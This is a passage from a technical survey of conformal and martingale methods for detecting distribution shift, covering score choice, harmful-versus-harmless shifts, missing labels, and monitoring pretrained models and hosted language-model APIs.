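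Most anomaly scores measure how unusual an observation is compared with the old data, without using the new distribution. This can make them very slow to detect a shift when there are many features. Suppose 50 independent features each follow N(0,1), and the mean of one of them rises by 1.2. The KL divergence is 0.72, as before. If a density model has learned the old distribution perfectly, its score is half the sum of the squared features, plus a constant. The 49 unchanged features add so much noise to this sum that the divergence between the old and new scores is only about 0.01. By the delay formula, detection takes about 70 times as long as with the density ratio, which depends only on the feature that shifted.

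A shift can also make observations look less unusual. If the data change from N(0,1) to N(0,0.7²), more of them lie near the center, where the density model gives its lowest scores. A test that flags only high scores will then raise fewer alarms than before the shift. A martingale that also bets on large p-values can detect this kind of shift.

The other common scores also miss some kinds of shift. An isolation forest cuts the data at random places, one feature at a time, and gives a high score to observations that end up alone after few cuts. The distance to the nearest neighbor is high for an image unlike any earlier one, but it may not change if a familiar kind of image becomes three times as common.

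| Score | Most sensitive to | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log density | Inputs that used to be rare | Small changes in a few of many features |
| Isolation forest | Extreme values of single features | Changed relationships between features |
| Distance to nearest neighbor | Inputs unlike any earlier one | A new mix of familiar inputs |
| Classifier entropy or low confidence | Inputs that the classifier finds ambiguous | Strange inputs that it classifies confidently |
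| Prediction error | Changes that make predictions better or worse | Changes that leave the errors alone, and any change before labels arrive |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | Any difference it can learn | Differences that need more new data to learn |

### Classifiers that tell old data from new

A classifier trained to tell equal numbers of old and new observations apart estimates the probability p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x)). This probability increases with the density ratio, so an ideal classifier ranks observations in the same order as the ratio and gives the same conformal p-values.

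AdaDetect, the method described earlier that trains a classifier on a mixture of reference data and new observations, uses this fact. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) proves that the density ratio is the best score for finding outliers in a batch. Among rules that flag every score above a threshold, the one that uses the density ratio finds the most outliers for a given share of false alarms, as measured by a large-sample version of the false discovery rate.

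The ordinary observations in the mixture bring an ideal classifier's probabilities closer together but don't change how it ranks observations. In the experiments, the classifier compares 4,000 old observations with a mixture of 1,000 reference observations and 1,000 new ones, 100 of which are outliers, so outliers make up 5% of the mixture. Suppose one kind of image is 50 times as common among outliers as among ordinary images. It is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 times as common in the mixture as in the old data, and an ideal classifier gives it a 63% probability of coming from the mixture. An image that is equally common among outliers and ordinary images gets 33%.

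The training objective matters too. Minimizing cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, moves the score toward the ideal probability. The hinge loss, which support vector machines (SVMs) use, moves it toward a yes-or-no answer, so in the limit most of the ranking is lost because scores tie.

Marandon and colleagues compared scores on six data sets, using the same kind of conformal p-values and a target false discovery rate of 10% throughout. The table shows the average share of outliers found with each score. The first two rows are one-class scores, which learn only from ordinary data. The third estimates the two densities separately and divides them. The last three are classifiers trained to tell old data from the mixture.

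| Score | Shuttle sensors | Credit card fraud | Network intrusions | Mammography | Musk molecules | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 45% | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Estimated density ratio | 44% | 12% | 11% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| SVM classifier | 85% | 68% | 66% | 43% | 40% | 52% |
| Random forest classifier | 99% | 85% | 99% | 48% | 4% | 3% |
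| Neural network classifier | 76% | 80% | 52% | 47% | 11% | 1% |

The average false discovery rate was at most 10% in every case, so the differences in the table are differences in power. The SVM did best on the molecules and the digits even though its loss is worse in theory. When data is limited, what a classifier learns from it can matter more than what it would learn from unlimited data.

For the digits, the ordinary images were 4s and the outliers were 9s. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, found 93% of the outliers when trained as a classifier, but a one-class score based on the same kind of network found only 3%. The improvement therefore came mainly from training the network on examples of the new data.

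### When simpler scores win

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, AdaDetect's classifiers had the lowest power in every setting. The old data consisted of only 150 observations with 50 features each, scattered around 30 centers, and the outliers were spread more widely around the same centers. Batches contained 50 or 200 observations, of which 20% or 40% were outliers. When AdaDetect trained on half of the old data, it had an average of 2.5 old observations per center, which is very little for learning what distinguishes the outliers. A one-class score already gives distant observations unusual scores, without having to learn this from the outliers.

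The full conformal version of the one-class scores, which doesn't split the old data, had the highest power. The split versions also beat AdaDetect, with reference sets as large as AdaDetect's. AdaDetect's lower power must therefore be due to its classifiers' scores, not just to a shortage of reference data.

In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) found that one-class scores can be much more powerful on real data than classifiers trained on known outliers, especially when there are many features and few outliers.

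A fixed score naturally suits large, sudden shifts, and a learned score suits subtle ones that last. A bound by Marandon and colleagues helps explain why. For a given type of classifier, the bound on the power lost by learning from limited data is proportional to 1/(share of outliers × √sample size), if all the samples grow together. Halving the share of outliers therefore takes four times as much data to keep the same bound. The mammography services in the first example could wait for thousands of images, but a classifier that must raise an alarm within 20 images has almost nothing to learn from.

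### Learning a score during monitoring

In a stream, a score that learns from earlier observations can break the guarantee in the same way that reused training images do. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 0 for every earlier observation and 1 for anything else. If no two observations are identical, the newest one always has the highest score.

Their own detector avoids this by keeping a fixed score and reordering its ranks with a histogram of earlier p-values. If the score's distribution widens, for example, the histogram can show that ranks at both ends have become more common. But reordering the ranks can't recover information that the fixed score has discarded.

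The published settings also make the histogram too coarse for practical use. In the version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the number of bins is at most the eighth root of the logarithm of the stream's length, rounded down to a power of two. A second bin appears only when the logarithm reaches 256, which takes about 10¹¹¹ observations. With a single bin, the order of the ranks never changes, so the detector keeps its original score in any real stream. The theorem about the shortest possible delay concerns the limit of extremely long streams, and a practical detector would need a finer histogram.

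A hospital that tests images in batches can use a simpler approach. It trains a classifier to tell January's images from old ones, then uses it to score February's images and a separate set of reference images. The test is valid because the classifier wasn't trained on either set. But the classifier can learn about the shift only if the shift began by January. AdaDetect doesn't require waiting another month because it learns from the batch it tests.

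### Choosing among several scores

Trying several scores and reporting the one that detects the most makes false alarms more likely. If ten scores gave independent p-values, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Liang and colleagues warn against this and report that it severely inflated false alarms in their experiments.

The simplest remedy is to use all ten scores with the Bonferroni correction. An alarm then requires a p-value of at most 0.005 from at least one score, which takes at least 199 reference observations instead of 19. In a stream, each score gets its own martingale, with an alarm at a wealth of 200 instead of 20. Averaging the ten wealths and keeping the alarm at 20 is riskier, because each wealth is guaranteed to be a martingale only relative to its own score's p-values, and the average depends on the p-values of all ten.

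Raising the threshold delays an alarm less than using a bad score does. For a shift from N(0,1) to N(1.2,1) at the start of betting, with a large reference set and ideal bets, the raw value takes about 4.2 observations to reach a wealth of 20 and 7.4 to reach 200. The sign takes about 8.9 to reach 20. A user who tracks ten scores, including the raw value, with a threshold of 200 would therefore expect an alarm sooner than a user who tracks only the sign with a threshold of 20.

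A test can also choose a score from the data, if the choice doesn't depend on which observations are new. Marandon and colleagues set aside some of the old data and pool the reference data and new observations into one batch. They count how many members of this batch each candidate score would flag, pick the score with the highest count, and then run the real test. When they used this procedure to tune neural networks, the share of outliers found rose from 52% to 74% on the network intrusions and from 76% to 84% on the shuttle data. It fell from 80% to 76% on the credit card data and from 47% to 42% on mammography. They suggest including simple scores among the candidates to guard against overfitting.

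Lee and colleagues choose scoring models separately for each new observation. Their method adds the observation to the reference data, then treats the highest-scoring member as new and the rest as reference data. It counts how many observations the test would then flag, repeats the count for every model, and combines the scores of the best three. With ten candidate models, the method found nearly as many outliers as the best single model chosen in hindsight. It also came close to the best of 12 models at finding 20 malicious prompts among 100 prompts to a language model, with 2,000 harmless prompts as reference data.

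Choosing a different score for each observation makes the false discovery rate harder to control. Each p-value is still valid on its own, but the p-values may no longer have the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs. Lee and colleagues construct a case where the procedure's false discovery rate exceeds the target. They therefore use e-values, for which a similar procedure controls the rate under any dependence.

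If a hospital has examples of past outliers, it can use them to choose a model or build a better score. Liang and colleagues compute one p-value that measures how unusual an image is among ordinary reference images and another that measures how unusual it is among known outliers. The smaller the ratio of the first to the second, the more the image looks like an outlier. The method then ranks this ratio among those of the reference images, which makes the final p-value valid even if future outliers don't resemble past ones. On image data, the method often did almost as well as the best one-class score or classifier chosen in hindsight, and sometimes better than both.

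Another option is to combine scores instead of choosing among them. *Combine and Conquer* converts many scores for detecting unusual inputs into p-values, which puts them on a common scale, and then merges them with methods from meta-analysis. The p-values for one image depend on each other, so the usual thresholds for merged p-values may not hold. But the merged value is itself a score, so a hospital can rank each new image's merged value among those of its reference images. If the hospital fixes the conversion using separate data, the resulting conformal p-value is valid however strongly the original scores are related.

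## Can an alarm tell a harmful shift from a harmless one?

A conformal alarm is evidence that the observations are not exchangeable, but it doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. If a screening service starts inviting women from a second town, the mix of inputs changes, and a sensitive test will raise an alarm even if the model is just as accurate on their mammograms. The test may also raise an alarm if images arrive in correlated runs, for example because a mobile unit visits one village after another. To tell a harmful shift from a harmless one, a hospital has to define harm, and it usually needs labels for some of the new data.

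### The size of a shift and the damage it does

The same shift can harm one model and barely affect another. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight classification tasks from a company's supply chain during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated prediction sets on records from February to July, and tested them on later records. The sets were supposed to contain the true label 90% of the time. Coverage fell by only 0.1 percentage points for predicting the sales office, but by 77.1 points, from 90.8% to 13.7%, for predicting payment terms.

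Three standard shift indicators flagged all eight tasks. The indicators were a kernel-based distance between distributions, a classifier trained to tell old data from new, and the population stability index, a measure from credit scoring. The rank correlation between each indicator and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and none of the three indicators is a conformal test. The classifier also scored above 99.9% on every task, so its scores varied too little for a correlation to be informative. Still, the indicators flagged both a task that lost 0.1 points of coverage and one that lost 77, so their alarms don't help in deciding whether to retrain.

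The damage depended partly on how each model used its inputs. Two of the worst models relied mainly on transaction numbers, which rarely recurred in the later data. Lee measured how much of a model's total feature importance came from its top feature. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage for gradient-boosted trees, but only 0.30 for random forests.

### The objection to conformal martingales

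*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) argues that an alarm should depend on a performance measure the user chooses. Its example has two overlapping classes and a shift that changes only how common each class is. Class 1 makes up 25% of the original data, and the classifier is the best possible one for that mix.

By their formula, the classifier misclassifies 32.6% of class 1 and 6.1% of class 0, so its overall error rate is 12.7%. If class 1 grows to 75% of the data, the error rate roughly doubles to 26.0%. If class 1 instead shrinks to 10%, which is also a label shift, the error rate falls to 8.7%.

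Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal martingales on such data 50 times per scenario. Their score was based on the total probability that the classifier gives to labels it ranks above the true one. The martingales did not detect the shift when every observation came from the 75% mix, and only a small fraction detected it when 100 observations from the original mix came first.

They then raised the share of class 1 slowly, by 5 percentage points after every 75 observations. In one scenario it rose from 10% to 45%, which they count as benign, and in another from 50% to 85%, which they count as harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both and had little power to detect either rise. The only rise the martingales detected consistently was a faster one, from 10% to 90%.

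Some of these failures come from the lack of reference data. A stream that follows the 75% mix from its first observation is exchangeable, so a valid test should not raise an alarm. In the two slow scenarios, the martingale has no sample from before the shift, so it can compare later observations only with earlier ones from the same changing stream. A fixed reference set from before the shift would help with both problems. But such a test would also react to a change that makes the classifier more accurate, so the main objection would remain.

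### Tracking the error rate

The alternative that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose is to monitor the model's average loss, or risk. The loss can be any bounded measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The method works in three steps:

1. Use labeled data from before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound U on the original risk.
2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound L on the risk since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, so that the user can check it after every label.
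3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance.

If U fails with probability at most 2.5% and L ever fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The shift can take any form, and the risk may keep changing as long as the observations are independent and the bound allows for a changing mean.

In the example, U is about 2.5 points above the original error rate with 1,000 labeled observations. With a tolerance of 5 points, the method can raise an alarm only after establishing that the error rate exceeds about 20.2%. It will detect a rise to 26% but almost never a rise to 19%, which is also outside the tolerance.

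The tolerance lets users ignore visible but harmless changes. In a test with corrupted images of handwritten digits, shifting the digit's position was the only corruption that consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 points. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that people would probably consider this the least harmful corruption. For prediction sets on small color photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced coverage by more than 5 points.

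When the risk changes over time, the method tests the average risk since deployment, so a long period of low risk can hide later harm. If a model has a 10% error rate on its first 10,000 images and 20% after that, the average passes 15% only after another 10,000 images. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every observation. It replaces the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with a minimum average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm. Its computation grows with the square of the number of observations.

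Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the current risk ever exceeds a fixed limit ε. They bet directly on the losses instead of on p-values. If z is the latest loss, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where the gambler chooses λ between 0 and 1/ε before seeing the loss. If the expected loss, given the past, never exceeds ε, the gambler can't expect to profit, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before. This requires no assumption about the type of shift, and the observations don't have to be independent. The limit is fixed in advance, so the test needs no reference data either.

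If the limit is a 10% error rate and λ is 1.11, each error doubles the wealth and each correct answer reduces it by 11%. At a true error rate of 20%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 labeled images.

In practice, the gambler has to learn λ from earlier losses. Under the rule that Timans and colleagues use, the gambler doesn't bet while the average observed loss is below the limit. If the error rate were 5% for the first 10,000 images and then rose to 20%, the average would exceed a 10% limit only after another 5,000 images. They therefore also use sliding windows of the most recent observations, which shorten the delay but, as they note, make false alarms more likely.

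They tested the method on satellite images from 16 years, with a classifier trained on the first 11 years. Coverage of the classifier's prediction sets improved slightly in the second year of the stream, then became much worse. They also used sensor data from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. In both cases, their method had the shortest delays among methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Raising an alarm whenever the plain average of the losses passed the limit was faster, but some of those alarms were premature.

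### Separating prevalence from appearance

Some harmful shifts are easy to repair. In the example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, the classes look the same and only their frequencies change. When class 1 grows to 75% of the data, moving the classifier's threshold lowers the error rate from 26.0% to 12.7% without retraining. A change in how a class looks is more serious because a new threshold may not be enough.

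In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) built martingales to detect this second kind of change. They use class-conditional p-values, which compare a new cancer case only with earlier cancer cases. A change in P(Y) alone leaves these p-values uniform, so the martingales detect only changes in P(X | Y). Vovk calls such changes concept shift, though the term more often refers to changes in P(Y | X).

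This also removes one kind of unfounded concern about correlated data. In a handwritten English letter, "q" is almost always followed by "u", so the characters are not exchangeable. But the instances of "q" may well be exchangeable with one another, and the test requires only that. Similarly, a hospital could monitor how cancers look even if cancer cases arrive in clusters.

A second martingale can monitor the labels, using a score that is the same for all members of a class. Vovk proves that the two sequences of p-values are independent if the data are exchangeable and each sequence uses its own random tie-breaking. The product of the two martingales is therefore also a valid martingale, and its log wealth is the evidence for a change in appearance plus the evidence for a change in prevalence.

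Vovk applied this to 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. An ordinary martingale ended with a wealth of more than 10¹⁸. The martingale for appearance reached about 10¹⁰, growing mostly over the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The martingale for labels ended even higher than the ordinary one, so a change in the mix of digits could explain the whole alarm. But how the evidence divides between appearance and labels depends on the score. When Vovk used the distance to the nearest digit of the same class, the evidence for a change in appearance became much stronger and the evidence for a change in labels weaker.

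Neither martingale measures whether a shift is harmful. The martingale for appearance should not raise an alarm when the error rate doubles only because class prevalence changed, and it may raise one when a class becomes easier to recognize.

### Weighted p-values

Covariate shift calls for a different comparison, because the mix of inputs changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, test whether P(Y | X) has changed by giving more weight to reference observations that resemble the new data. The weights come from the density ratio of the inputs,

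r(x) = new density of x / old density of x.

The weighted conformal p-value is the sum of r(x) over the observations that score at least as high as the new one, divided by the sum of r(x) over all observations. Both sums include the new observation. If r(x) is 1 everywhere, this is the ordinary p-value.

Suppose 10 of 100 reference women are over 70, but 40% of new women are. The ratio of the new share to the reference share is then 4 for women over 70 and 2/3 for younger women. A new woman over 70 has a prediction error that only four reference women, all over 70, match or exceed. Her ordinary p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05. Her weighted p-value is (4 + 4 × 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.19. Her error is not unusual for her age, so the change in the age mix no longer causes an alarm.

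The weights are right if only the distribution of inputs has changed. The probability of each label given its input is then the same before and after the change. If we know all 101 observations but not which one is new, these probabilities cancel, so the chance that a particular observation is the new one is proportional to r(x).

Hu and Lei score each observation by estimating how much more probable its label has become given its input. They give each tested observation its own batch of reference data, so that the p-values are independent apart from errors in the estimates, and then test whether the average p-value is below 1/2. The method requires labeled observations from both periods, some to estimate the scores and others to run the test.

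An inaccurate score only reduces power, but inaccurate weights can cause false alarms. The table shows the false-alarm rate in a simulation with five features, a nominal level of 5% and 50 reference observations per batch. The columns give the type of classifier used to estimate the density ratios.

| Labeled new observations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
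| 200 | 5.4% | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| 500 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 100% |

The random forest's weights became more accurate with more data, but its false-alarm rate still rose as the number of p-values in the test grew from 38 to 588. With 38 p-values, the test rejects if their average is below 0.423. With 588, it rejects below 0.480, so a small bias that the smaller test would often miss is almost certain to cause an alarm in the larger one. Hu and Lei's theorem therefore requires the error in the ratio to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of p-values.

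On real data, the choice of classifier can determine the result. Hu and Lei divided measurements of aircraft wing noise by wind speed. With logistic regression, the median p-value was at most 0.003, but with a neural network it was between 0.29 and 0.50. They trusted the neural network more because it was better at telling the two groups apart.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

WATCH, a monitoring system developed by Prinster and colleagues, runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, scored by the distance to the nearest neighbor. The other uses the prediction errors and starts with ordinary p-values. When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, uses it to estimate the density ratio, and switches the second martingale to weighted p-values. It keeps updating the ratio as data arrive.

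The combination of the two results suggests a cause:

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | Covariate shift that WATCH can adapt to |
| High | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Low | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is only suggestive. If both the inputs and P(Y | X) change, the result looks like an extreme covariate shift. A low input martingale may also mean that the nearest-neighbor score missed a change in the inputs.

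The weighted martingale tests the null hypothesis that P(Y | X) has not changed and the estimated density ratio is correct. If the ratio were exactly right, even a severe covariate shift would leave the weighted p-values uniform. WATCH can therefore detect an extreme covariate shift only when its estimate of the ratio is wrong. Suppose a service starts to see more older women, for whom its model is less accurate. If WATCH estimates the ratio well, it will widen the prediction intervals where necessary and raise no alarm, even though the average prediction error has increased.

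The first four versions of the paper wrongly stated that the weighted p-values were independent under any null hypothesis that gives the right weights. The fifth version includes a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform but the third depends on the second. It therefore adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Independent observations meet this condition, so it holds under the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests. Prinster and colleagues write that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

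The software also departs from the theorem by no longer adding to the reference data once WATCH starts adapting, which saves computation. The theorem covers p-values that rank each observation among all the earlier ones. After adaptation starts, the p-values instead share a fixed reference set, which makes them dependent for the reasons explained earlier.

In the experiments, WATCH avoided some unnecessary alarms. On US medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a covariate shift that did not reduce coverage below the 90% target. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one did not, and its prediction intervals became narrower. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold for the two milder shifts and raised an alarm for the most severe one. The photograph results are averages over only five runs.

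They also compared the delay in detecting concept shifts with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracking method, with the tolerance set to zero. The first two columns show results with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, and the last two show results with a required average run length of 20,000.

| Data | Weighted martingale, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | Weighted martingale, run length | Error tracking, run length |
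|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the 1% limit, the martingale was more than three times as fast as error tracking. With the run-length criterion, the difference was much smaller, and error tracking was slightly faster on the bike data. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as weighted ones. The error tracker recorded only whether each prediction interval missed the true value, while the martingale also used the size of the error, which probably explains part of its advantage. These results don't contradict the failures that Podkopaev and Ramdas found, because here the martingales had plenty of data from before the shift.

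### When labels are late or missing

All the methods for detecting a change in how labels relate to inputs need labels. If labels arrive late, error tracking can process them in batches, and its guarantee still holds. But no alarm can come before the labels do, and in breast screening that can take years. Labels may also be available for only some cases. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis only for the women it recalls, its error count leaves out the cancers it missed.

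Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first model's error from the input. The second model only flags inputs likely to have high errors, because averaging its predictions works badly if it is inaccurate. They use labeled data from before deployment to choose one threshold for what counts as a high error and another for flagging, so that at most 20% of flags are wrong. During deployment, they track the share of flagged inputs.

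Suppose the second model flags 10% of the original images, made up of 8% that have high errors and 2% that are false flags. Later it flags 16% of new images. If false flags still make up at most 2% of all images, at least 14% of the new images have high errors, well above the original 8%. The method allows for sampling error in these shares and raises an alarm when the increase is large enough.

The crucial assumption is that the share of false flags doesn't rise. If the hospital starts seeing more women whom the model diagnoses correctly even though their images look difficult, the increase from 10% to 16% could consist entirely of false flags. Even if the assumption holds, the method can't detect a pure concept shift, because the flags depend only on the inputs.

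Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, then used it on other states and years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averages the predicted errors, detected 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false.

A stronger assumption about the type of shift can replace an error model. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that detectors without labels can handle more than covariate shift if such assumptions are reasonable. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the class frequencies change, which makes that change detectable from unlabeled data.

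In the two-class example, this assumption lets the user calculate the new error rate without any new labels. The classifier correctly identifies 67.4% of class 1 and wrongly assigns 6.1% of class 0 to class 1. With the original class mix, it predicts class 1 for 21% of observations. If this figure rises to 52% and the shift is purely a label shift, class 1 must make up (0.52 − 0.061)/(0.674 − 0.061), or about 75%, of the data, and the error rate must be about 26%. But if a new scanner has made class 0 look more like class 1, the figure could reach 52% with no change in prevalence, and the calculated error rate would be wrong.

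## What changes when the score comes from a large pretrained model?

A large pretrained model is a neural network that one organization trains on a large, general collection of text, images or other data and that others reuse for their own tasks. The conformal proof applies to any fixed scoring function, including one based on such a model. But users rarely know what the training data contained, and a provider can change a hosted model without telling them. In chatbot conversations, each message also depends on the ones before it. For any of these reasons, a monitor may raise an alarm even though the incoming data have not shifted.

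### Three roles

A pretrained model can supply features for a small scorer, produce the score itself, or be the system under test, and the meaning of an alarm depends on which role the model has.

A pretrained model can also supply features. It turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it, and the user trains a small scorer on the embeddings. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 old mammograms. It computes their embeddings with DINOv2, the vision model from the drift localization tests, and trains a one-class scorer on 1,001 of them. The other 999 images are the reference data. A new image that scores above all 999 has a p-value of 0.001 and raises an alarm. The alarm means that the image looks unlike the old ones in some feature that the embedding preserves. If DINOv2 gives sharp and blurred copies of an image nearly the same embedding, the scorer can hardly detect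 blur. Hinder and colleagues leave the effect of the choice of embedding to future work.

When the score is the pretrained model's own output, no data are needed for training, so all the old data can serve as reference data. Suppose a company sends the first message of each chatbot session to Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier that outputs the probability that a message is unsafe. The reference data are the first messages of 999 earlier sessions, each from a different user. The company ranks each new score among the scores of these messages, breaking ties at random, and bets on the ranks with one of the martingales for fixed reference sets. An alarm means that the distribution of these probabilities has changed. Users may be making more harmful requests or writing about a topic for which the classifier outputs intermediate probabilities, or the classifier may have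 changed.

In the third role, the model is the system being monitored. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that a hosted language model has the same parameters now as at the start. Suppose a hospital randomly splits 1,998 test questions with known answers into two halves. On the first day, it sends one half to the model and records the negative log probability of each correct answer, which gives 999 reference scores. Each day after that, it sends 20 questions from the other half, which lasts for 50 days, and bets on the ranks of their scores. Because chance alone decided which questions went first, the scores are exchangeable if the model stays the same and its answers vary independently. An alarm means that the provider has changed something, such as the model's weights or its standing instructions, since a shift in what real users ask can't affect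 these scores.

Sending the same question before and after a possible change can be more sensitive, because it removes the differences between questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that log probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. It uses a statistical test because even an unchanged model's log probabilities vary a little between requests. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities.

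An unchanged model can also start to fail because its inputs have changed. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with TabPFN and TabICL, pretrained models that classify the rows of a table using labeled examples supplied with each query. For each new batch, the method briefly fine-tunes part of the model to keep classifying a small labeled "anchor" set correctly but predict different labels for the batch than it did before. If the batch resembles the anchors, these goals conflict and the loss on the anchors stays high, so a low anchor loss is a sign of a shift.

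Here each batch gets one score, the negative of its anchor loss, and the reference data are K batches from before any shift. The probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is 6% for α = 0.05 and K = 99. The reference batches need to be separate draws, because batches resampled from one small data set vary too little. On 14 data sets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and raised alarms about harmless ones much less often. But in the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to help choose the learning rate, and they note that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this.

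### Reference data from the pretraining set

A pretrained model may have seen the reference data during pretraining, so its users can unknowingly make the mistake described earlier of reusing training data as reference data.

Suppose the score is a language model's average negative log probability per word. Scores follow N(0,1) for texts outside the training data, and training on a text lowers its score by 0.5. If the model was trained on every reference text but none of the new ones, a test at the 5% level flags 12.6% of new texts. Their p-values average 0.36 instead of 0.5, so a martingale would soon raise an alarm.

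Matching texts by difficulty doesn't remove the gap between training texts and other texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) grouped texts by how hard they were for a reference model, then compared the two kinds of text on a memorization signal based on word probabilities. Among the easiest texts, the signal averaged 0.312 for training texts and 0.041 for others. Among the hardest, it averaged 0.279 for training texts and 0.005 for others.

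Older texts are more likely to be in the training data and also tend to cover different topics. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that methods for recognizing training texts did much better when the texts outside the training data came from a later period, because the methods were partly detecting the period. Conversely, when a drift monitor compares new texts with old ones, an alarm may reflect the model's memorization of the old texts instead of new topics.

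Users can test for overlap by relying on exchangeability again. If a benchmark's examples are in arbitrary order and the model wasn't trained on them, it should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) ran such a test on 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Two gave p-values below 0.01, while chance alone would produce about 0.12 such results on average. A high p-value doesn't rule out overlap, so it is safer to collect reference data after the model's training ended, or to use private records that the model's developer never had.

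Overlap can also make a method look more powerful than it is. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) points out that CLIP, a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images, may already have learned about categories that a benchmark treats as new. The paper suggests testing on specialized images instead, such as pathology slides. In the localization tests, one set of images was released two months after DINOv2, so Hinder and colleagues consider overlap unlikely but can't rule it out.

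### Changes to the model or its settings

Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. They can also change its temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more extreme when it is low and more even when it is high. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. For the same question, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. The entropy score is 0.50 at temperature 1, 0.22 at 0.5 and 0.64 at 2.

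In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the consequences for eight small language models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 12 settings, combining three number formats with four temperatures, and built prediction sets meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often the sets did so, averaged over the eight models, when the models ran in a 4-bit format at temperature 0.5. The columns differ only in the settings that produced the reference scores.

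| Benchmark | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On MMLU-Pro, a drift monitor using the same scores at the 10% level would flag the questions whose prediction sets leave out the correct answer. After an average change of settings, that is about 36% of the questions.

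Temperature seems to have affected coverage more than number format did on MMLU-Pro. Under mismatched settings, coverage averaged 64.8% across the three formats when the models ran at temperature 0.5, and 84.2% across the four temperatures when they ran in the 4-bit format. These averages don't fully separate the effects of temperature and format, because the reference scores came from settings that varied in both. Results also differed greatly between models, with worst-case coverage in the 4-bit comparison on DBpedia-14 ranging from 22% for one model to 89% for another.

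A user who knows the settings have changed and has kept the reference inputs can avoid the problem by scoring those inputs again under the new settings. If the user doesn't know which of several settings is active, they can compute a threshold for each and raise an alarm only above the highest. Doula and Mühlhäuser used this approach for prediction sets, and it restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. In a monitor, it would reduce the power to detect a shift.

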